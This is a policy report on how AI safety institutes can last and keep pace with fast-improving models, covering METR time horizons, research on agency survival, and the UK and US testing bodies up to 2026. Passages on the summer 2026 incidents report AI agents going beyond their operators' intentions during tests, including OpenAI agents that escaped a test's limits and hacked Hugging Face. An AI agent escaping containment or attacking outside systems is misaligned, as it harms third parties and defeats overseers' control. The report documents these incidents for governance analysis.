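# Lasting institutions for AI safety and security, and how they can keep pace with the technology

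## Why AI safety bodies must both last and change

Since 2023, governments have set up organisations to examine advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for dangers to the public. Some test AI models, while others write rules for the companies that build them or check compliance. Their work covers both safety, which means preventing unintended harm, and security, which means preventing theft, sabotage and deliberate misuse. They focus mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop. The organisations need years to hire specialists, gain access to models and settle their legal position, but the models change within months.

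### What a standing body does

A standing body is an organisation with a continuing task, staff and budget. Unlike a summit or a one-off commission, it is still at work when the next model arrives. It may monitor the technology and warn ministers of what is coming, or test models before release (pre-deployment evaluation) or afterwards. It may also write rules, inspect companies, investigate accidents and enforce the law with fines or bans, though few bodies do all of this.

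The British AI Safety Institute began with a narrow remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, conducting research, and sharing information between companies, governments and academics. The paper also states that the institute is not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for companies' decisions to release models. Such a body can influence events only through its findings, so it needs early access to new models and tests that work on them.

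### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules and bodies meant to govern it. The term is the subtitle of Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's 2011 collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Rules fall behind because legislatures deadlock, agencies must follow long procedures to change a rule, and courts take years to decide a case. As a result, some technologies operate under outdated rules and others under none.

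Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that AI capabilities are advancing faster than governments can legislate, regulators can recruit or courts can assign responsibility. Both took part in the work of the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and both advocate an international agency. Even if a parliament passes an emergency law in days, regulators still have to recruit people who know how to test a frontier model.

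Even a government that acts quickly has to know what to act on. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody can then foresee its harms well enough to know which change to make. By the time the harms are clear, businesses, habits and infrastructure have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century that considered dust from untarred roads the motor car's most serious problem.

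Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. With AI, the time available for correction can be short. After a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies. The dilemma is one of the better arguments for a standing body, because somebody has to be watching when a harm has become visible and is still practical to fix.

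### A worked example: time horizons and government calendars

A measure from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, makes the mismatch concrete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. AI agents then attempt the same tasks six times each. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time, and the agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, so an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes in much less than two hours.

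Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, put the doubling time of these horizons at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, against roughly one hour in March 2025. If the pace held, horizons would grow in *t* months by a factor of

2^(*t*/3.6)

which comes to about 1.8 in a quarter, 10 in a year and 1,000 in three years.

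A testing body that reviews its methods every quarter would face models with horizons nearly twice as long at each review, which a well-run team might manage. If its staff and computing budget were fixed once a year, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the end of that year, and the body would still be paying for tests it had planned for one-day tasks. A law that takes three years from first draft to application would face models with horizons of some 27,000 hours, more than thirteen years of full-time work. That last number is hardly a forecast, but it suggests that legislators cannot write the technical detail of such a law in advance.

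METR has had trouble keeping its own tests up to date with the technology. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the new set. Even METR, which can change its tests without a minister's permission, had kept them adequate at the top of the range for little more than three months.

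METR's January analysis gave several figures besides the 3.6 months used in the example, depending on the period and the tasks. The table applies the same formula to each to show how much the example depends on that figure.

| Doubling time | Growth in a quarter | In a year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models from 2019 on) | 1.4 | 3.6 | 48 |
| 131 days (models from 2023 on) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 330 |
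| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 1.8 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 89 days (models from 2024 on) | 2.0 | 17 | 5,300 |

The results differ a hundredfold over three years, so the formula is useless for long-range prediction. But even the slowest trend more than triples the horizon in one year, so an annual cycle looks slow on any of these estimates.

The measurements are rough. In January METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, also allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is fairly reassuring for a body planning its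 calendar, since the calendar depends on the growth rate.

However, the same proportional increase in task length can be harder for AI systems at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) recalculated the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold rise next year may therefore represent more or less progress than a past one.

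The trend also doesn't cover everything that AI does. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can use those checks to train models.

In a harsher criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the benchmark trend with data OpenAI and Google released on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons implied by the trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If that slower growth holds up, it weakens the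 worked example as well as the headline numbers. But Naam converted scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Some of the dangers that concern a safety body are also more like benchmark tasks than office work. For example, an attacker trying to break into a server has a well-specified task and knows when it is done.

Whatever the data show, the trend could slow if money, chips or ideas run short, or speed up if AI accelerates AI research. A time horizon also does not measure how much harm a model can do, which depends on its knowledge of weapons or software flaws, who can use it, its safeguards and society's defences. Horizons could grow tenfold with little new danger, or a small gain in one field of biology could matter a great deal. A safety body can therefore use the calculation to estimate how soon its understanding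 of the technology may go out of date, but not to predict what will have changed.

### Protection against freedom to revise

An AI safety body could keep up with the technology by rewriting its methods and rules whenever it needs to, but other people could also use that freedom for their own purposes.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. In the best-known version of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery. Officials may depend on companies for information, recruit from them and hope to work for them later, and companies will send experts to consultations where nobody represents the public. AI developers hold the models and employ many of the people who understand them, so the pressure towards capture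 is unusually strong. Every revision of a rule gives them another chance to influence it. The flexibility that allows these revisions also lets a new government narrow a body's task, leave its posts empty or give it a new name and purpose. The American testing centre, for example, has had three names since 2023.

Legal protection shields an AI safety body from some political interference, but it also makes the body harder to change, so the body can stay funded for years after its methods are out of date. If a statute lists the tests that the body must run, a hostile minister cannot cancel them, but the staff cannot drop them either once every new model passes. A fixed term keeps a director in office through an election, but also through a change in the technology that calls for a different kind of director.

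### How long agencies live

Political scientists have studied how long public bodies survive, mostly in the United States. The older view was that they hardly ever end. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman looked at 421 federal agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973. He found that 27 had ended by 1973, about 15 per cent of those that existed in 1923.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's method favoured survivors. Kaufman compared two years, so he missed any agency that opened and closed between them, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950. He also counted only agencies inside executive departments. Lewis used the federal government's manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and followed each one year by year. He did not count a change of name alone as a death. An agency had to lose its functions,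 or change its name, location and function together. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies had died. Lewis's article prints this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article.

Lewis then estimated what affected an agency's risk of closure in any given year. Agencies that Congress had established by law were about half as likely to close as those created by executive decision. The risk rose by about 67 per cent when the president was from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. It more than tripled when one party had controlled both Congress and the White House at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. Whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget made no clear difference. Other American work also points to politics, and Greasley and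 Hanretty's (2016) review of the field singles out the arrival of an "unfriendly majority". In Britain, ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that missed their performance targets were at no greater risk than the rest.

Good work does little to protect a public body from abolition, and honest findings can put it at greater risk. Lewis recounts how the Eisenhower administration abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had angered members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices. A body that tests AI models faces a similar risk, because its findings may harm companies that a government wants to promote.

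Statutory footing, where an act of the legislature establishes a body and its powers, is one form of protection. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, examined others: fixed terms for leaders, seats balanced between parties, detailed statutes, and exemption from presidential reorganisation or budget review. Agencies with such features lasted significantly longer. Lewis argues that this is because they stay closer to what Congress wants, and Congress decides whether they survive. The drawback, as the article's title suggests, is that each president inherits more agencies that the White House cannot steer.

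A few quiet years at the start are weak evidence that an agency will last. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians close an agency only after they have learned what it does, and in their data the risk of closure did not simply fall as agencies aged.

This evidence applies to AI only with caveats. Lewis left out research institutions, advisory bodies and offices too small for the government manual, and several AI bodies fall into these categories. The agencies that Congress chose to protect may also have had stronger support from the beginning, in which case that support, and not only the statute, helped them last. A new majority can repeal a law far more easily in a parliamentary system such as Britain's than in the United States. Closing an agency also rarely ends its work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in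 1995, it moved the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Such a move could still damage an AI testing body, since experienced staff may leave and the body may have to renegotiate access to companies' models.

### Planned adaptation

If protecting a body stops it from adapting, but making it easy to change leaves it vulnerable, one way out is to protect the process of revision. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) called this planned adaptation. Lawmakers commit in advance to reopening a rule, and somebody has a duty to gather the evidence that the review will need. A sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a set date, doesn't require anyone to gather evidence, so legislators may know no more when the date comes than they did at the start.

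The American limits on fine particles in the air are a standard example. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality limits every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. After the agency set a disputed limit for fine particles in 1997, Congress paid for a large research programme on their health effects, and the next review used the results. An official who wanted to weaken the limit had to do so in public, despite the evidence on record.

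The same case shows that scheduled reviews can run late. The agency finished its next review in 2006, nine years after the last. For AI, even a punctual five-year review would be far too slow, and an event may be a more useful trigger, such as a serious accident or a model passing most of a body's tests. Someone also has to pay for gathering evidence every year, even when nothing has gone wrong. The European Union's AI Act includes review clauses, but whether officials act on such clauses in time depends on the staff and funding available.

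### Six questions for every case

The chapters that follow put the same six questions to each body, whether it deals with AI, reactors or medicines.

- What is its legal basis? The American evidence makes this the natural place to start, though a statute that fixes too much detail can do harm of its own.
- Where does its money come from, and who can stop it? An annual grant, a fee on industry and a programme that needs reauthorisation, the legislature's periodic renewal of something that would otherwise lapse, all fail in different ways.
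- Can it hire and keep people with the necessary expertise, in competition with the companies it examines?
- What access does it have to models, records and staff, and does that access rest on law or on goodwill? METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what is at stake. Anthropic let METR see internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up its research, then used its agreed right to redact most of what METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had taken place, but readers could not check the reasoning.
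- How independent is it, both of ministers and of industry? A body may be well protected from one and not from the other.
- How long is its update cycle, the time it needs to notice a change, decide on a response and put that response into force? A body may notice within a week and still take three years over the rest.

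## The United Kingdom: a technical institute that depends on goodwill

Britain's AI Security Institute has been testing frontier models for longer than any other government body. It has no statutory basis, and companies voluntarily give it access to their models. In the autumn of 2026 the White House interfered with companies' choice to do so, and the British government had no legal power to restore the institute's access.

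### From task force to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a £100 million task force on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. That November, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into a standing body, the AI Safety Institute. The government argued that it had to test models itself because developers' safety research followed no common standard, and because tests bearing on national security required secret knowledge. For instance, a company can measure how well its model answers questions about pathogens, but it may not know which answers would help somebody build a weapon.

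The institute grew quickly. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, a chief technology officer, Jade Leung, and plans for an office in San Francisco, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Labour won the general election that July and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, still abbreviated AISI, with more emphasis on crime and national security. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, put its technical staff at over a hundred in October 2026.

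Until that summer the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July and broke up the ministry within days. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services. This brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister, because the Cabinet Office supports him and coordinates the rest of government. Burnham also set up a new AI Taskforce in his own office, unrelated to the task force of 2023. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described the overall result as a scattering of technology policy across government, since online safety went to the culture ministry and science to the business ministry.

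No statute establishes the institute, so Burnham could move it without new legislation, and a successor could close it just as easily. So far it has survived a change of governing party and then another change of prime minister, and Burnham has publicly credited Sunak with founding it. That is a better start than one would expect from Lewis's American figures, but it depends on politicians' continued goodwill. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it under the ministry that Burnham had broken up four months earlier.

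### How the institute works

The institute's job advertisements have offered a civil service salary plus a technical allowance, together worth up to about £145,000 for senior specialists. That is generous for the civil service but less than frontier developers typically pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with attracting leading technical people despite the lower pay, and call its technical staff its most critical asset.

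A small organisation like this can depend heavily on a few people. Leung had built up the institute's research programme and was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The government announced on 23 September 2026 that she would give up both full-time posts at the end of the month for personal reasons (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She stayed at the institute as vice-chair, but the government had not yet chosen a new adviser.

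Once it has the staff, the institute has to negotiate with each developer what kind of access it gets and for how many days before release, because no British law sets either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends a common vocabulary for the different levels of access. With black-box access, testers can send a model prompts and read its answers. White-box access also lets them examine its internal workings, and grey-box access is somewhere between the two.

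Its staff then set the model tasks in areas such as hacking and biology, and try to get round the safeguards that should stop it from helping criminals. They use Inspect, a software framework that the institute wrote and made freely available in May 2024. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model attempts them (whether it can run commands on a computer, for example) and a "scorer" that marks the results. These parts are separate, so testers can run a new model through an old test, or replace tasks that have become too easy, without rebuilding the rest.

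When the institute finds a weakness, it tells the developer, who can fix it before the public gets the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. But a developer who disagrees with a finding can release the model anyway. The institute also tests models after release, briefs ministers and publishes some of its research.

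The AI Security Institute also publishes the software behind its evaluations, and released more of it in June 2026. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, already use Inspect, the institute's testing framework. This gives Britain influence that no developer can withdraw, but the framework is of limited use to testers who have no access to a model.

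Taxpayers fund all of this, and companies pay no fees. In October 2026, ahead of its Budget, the government announced a package of AI measures (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It included an additional £120 million for the institute (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) and £100 million for a separate laboratory on AI and biological threats. Bloomberg had already called the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. A future chancellor could cut the money again without changing any law.

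### How it tracks the technology

The institute measures progress in hacking much as METR does in software engineering, by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in late 2025, estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months for some cyber tasks, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In May 2026 the institute published an estimate of much faster progress. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were substantially above that trend.

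Task lengths that double every eight months grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year, while those that double every five months grow by a factor of 5.3. The two estimates may not cover the same tasks, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of acceleration. Still, an organisation that had planned its tests around the earlier figure would have had to start again within about half a year. The institute noticed the change in good time, but ministers took longer to tell Parliament. If the trend had held, task lengths would have grown by about 70 per cent between May and the September statement.

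Narayan made the statement because of a series of accidents over the summer, in which AI agents went well beyond their operators' intentions during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. When it detected its own incident, it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It then began to restrict internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they ran and isolate the agents better.

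According to Narayan, existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents. That is reassuring about the technology but awkward for the institute, whose staff understood the danger better than almost anyone. RUSI recommends that security concerns should not prevent evaluations that matter for safety, but a developer that wants to withhold an unreleased model can now cite the incidents.

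### The access dispute of 2026

The institute's access to models was incomplete from the beginning. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the Commons science committee found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee considered this a breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley Park, and asked the next government to name those that had refused access.

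The dispute of 2026 began with the American government, which, according to Bloomberg, had blocked Anthropic earlier that year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Anthropic then launched a model called Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations only, and did not give it to the British institute. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model.

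On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

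Anthropic appears to have complied. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the September launch was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI did the same. Press reports said that the institute would not get OpenAI's new models either, but the company declined to comment.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), took this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Two days earlier Donald Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents.

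Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The real gap was longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report. On the institute's trend, in which cyber task lengths double every five months, they grow by only about 8 per cent in 17 days. A short interruption can still matter, because developers release new capabilities a whole model at a time, and three models had come out on a single day. A tester shut out that week misses the period in which a developer can still fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. The institute can later study a public model as any customer can, but that was no help with Mythos 5.1.

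The institute had no power to compel access, so it could not order the companies to comply or take them to court. The companies broke no British law by doing as the White House asked. The British government could only try to persuade Washington or the companies to change their minds.

A law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing before offering them in Britain might have helped, but only partly. It would have covered Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models if their makers wanted British customers. The companies could then have told the White House that they had a legal duty to meet, and might have had to delay the British launch if the White House insisted. The law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it in Britain. And no British statute can stop the United States from forbidding an American company to send a model abroad.

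### Four possible arrangements

By October the institute was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew (Taylor 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute*). People who want it to succeed disagree about what it should become.

The government has so far kept the institute inside a ministry, where it can work with the intelligence and cyber security agencies and get warnings to the Prime Minister quickly. The Prime Minister's evidence to MPs on Monday 30 November included a letter that the institute's directors had signed the day before. But the institute is very close to the politicians it advises. For a time its chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's personal adviser. The institute published the November letter at the Prime Minister's request, and a prime minister who disliked the contents might not have asked for it.

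The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, proposes making AISI an independent arm's-length body without regulatory powers. Ministers would still fund it but would have less control over what it studied and published. If Parliament also established it in law, a prime minister could no longer abolish it through a reorganisation. But AISI might lose some of its closeness to government, and without powers it could have done no more in September 2026 than the existing institute could.

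Parliamentary committees want various legal powers. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed case in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The report identified ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and any power to halt a release. The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access nor disclosure. Such cooperation also does not settle what happens when the institute considers a model dangerous and the developer does not.

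*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI systems. The regulator it proposed could exist alongside the institute, which could continue to test frontier models.

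Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that access will remain uncertain and suggest that the institute rely on it less. They want it to support Britain's private auditors of AI systems, a sector they credit with 12,500 jobs. Inspect could become the auditors' standard tool. The institute could help set requirements for auditing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. They concede that supporting the auditors goes beyond the institute's remit and would need a political decision. They also want the institute to do more research on subjects such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

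Private auditors could add many testers to the hundred or so experts in government. But they would depend on developers for access, as the institute does, and also for their fees. An institute with a duty to help British auditing firms grow might also find it harder to criticise one of them for poor work. The proposal makes most sense for companies and public services that use AI, because they can require an audit before buying a system. It does much less about a developer that will not show anyone its next model.

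### Would legal powers cost the institute the developers' trust?

The usual argument against legal powers is that they would ruin a good working relationship. A company that trusts the institute can hand over a model early and let its engineers speak freely about the model's weaknesses. If that information could later support an order against the company, its lawyers would want to check every answer. The institute might then receive only what the law required. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so they could also release their models in Britain later than elsewhere, or not at all.

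This is plausible, but British experience gives it little support. In 2024 the institute had no powers for developers to fear, yet some still withheld their models. In September 2026 access failed because of a White House request, and trust between the institute and Anthropic would not have prevented that.

Burnham told MPs in November, after talking to people at the leading companies, that some of them now favour intervention. Their support has some value, but a company can support regulation in general and still object when an inspector asks for a particular document. In the same session Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, reminded Burnham that Anthropic had redacted parts of METR's assessment.

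A tester that depends on a company's goodwill to get its next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, and outsiders cannot tell whether that has ever softened a finding. People also move between government and the companies. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research. Clifford's post was not at the institute, but the institute recruits from the same small pool of people who understand frontier AI.

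The business committee listed access to models and the power to stop a release as separate gaps, and Parliament need not give both powers to the same organisation. A law could require developers to give the institute access to each frontier model for a set period before release, and leave any decision to block the release to a regulator or a minister. Companies could still offer deeper access voluntarily, and would have reason to, since the institute tests for threats that they cannot assess on their own. This limited duty would probably do little damage to goodwill. Developers would have far more reason to be guarded with the institute's staff if the institute itself could stop a launch.

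The law would also have to allow for different forms of access. If a 2023 law had given testers only the right to put questions to a chatbot, it would have been of little use three years later, when they needed to watch agents work for days at a time.

### Parliament, the letter of November and the missing bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. It had introduced no such law by mid-October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them by then.

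The summer's accidents put the government under pressure. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked in the September letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that. Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration, in a letter to Byrne on 23 September. In his October speech, Narayan went a little further and promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

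In the same speech, Narayan recalled that Britain's early factory laws had achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed its first four factory inspectors. He meant this as an argument for expertise inside the state. It is also an argument for a law, because the AI Security Institute has over a hundred experts but no law for them to enforce.

The following day Byrne's committee opened its inquiry. It heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from the institute and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In its report five weeks later, the committee recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, rules for known risks and an international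 convention. It also warned that regulation would have to become more flexible to keep up with the technology.

The institute gave its own warning on 29 November, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Its two directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In further passages quoted in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), they wrote that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend, and that no reliable evidence suggests that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. They also cited a figure from OpenAI, which had valued its research agents'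 use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) is the official record, and Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) includes a transcript of the exchange on AI. Burnham told the committee that public and private organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He proposed four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Under the third, independent experts would check how developers manage risks, and might even work inside the companies. They would have much more access than the institute has now.

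*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published the same day, announced the government's next steps. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, as part of preparations for an agreement Burnham calls the Manchester Compact. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, so participation remained voluntary for the time being.

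The announcement did promise to pass one law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It sets security rules for essential services such as energy and health, extends them to data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill deals with the defence of computer systems and does not replace the law on frontier developers that Labour promised in 2024, which the government had still not introduced in early December.

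## The United States: a testing centre without a law behind it

Most of the leading AI developers are American companies, so the US government has far more influence over them than the British government does. Yet the US testing centre is smaller and less secure than the British institute. Neither body is backed by statute. In early November 2026, the US centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its reports and had about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

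### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and leaves most regulation to others. The institute could not demand access to models, so it had to negotiate for it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements letting it test major new models before and after release.

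The institute survived the change of president in January 2025, but according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, its name and mission changed. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its emphasis moved from safety towards standards and innovation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Its work also came to include comparisons with foreign rivals. That September, the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable than leading American models and easier to misuse.

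By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

By Lewis's definition the agency has survived, because it has stayed in NIST and still has models to test. Companies also kept signing up, with Google and Microsoft agreeing in May 2026 to give the government access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. By then the centre had agreements with five developers and had reported at least 40 evaluations, a respectable number for a small office. But an outsider can't tell from that number how long the testers had each model, how much of it they could examine, or whether any company changed a model as a result.

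### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Before the White House drafted its order on frontier models, some officials had publicly compared the oversight they wanted to an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine may go on sale in the United States. Both the May draft and the final text ruled out that kind of oversight (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump was to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology industry leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

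The order Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with hacking. It directs federal agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyber-attacks. The agencies must also set a threshold on those tests above which a model is a "covered frontier model".

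A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release, with protection for trade secrets. Selected "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, may also get early access so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Each step is voluntary. The law firm WilmerHale's client guide, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, stresses that the government has no veto and that developers still choose their release dates.

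The security agencies have the leading role. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists the departments in charge as the Treasury, War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security. They work through bodies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In the Federal Register text, the Commerce Department also takes part, through the director of NIST. But the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered. The order names advisers on that decision from the White House, CISA and the War Department, but none from Commerce, although Commerce's centre already had the agreements with developers.

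There are good reasons to involve the NSA. Its staff know how real attacks work, and developers cannot train their models to pass tests they have never seen. The agency can also replace an outdated test without waiting for Congress. But outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible, or notice if somebody raises it to spare a particular company. The threshold also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that is dangerous in biology could still fall below it.

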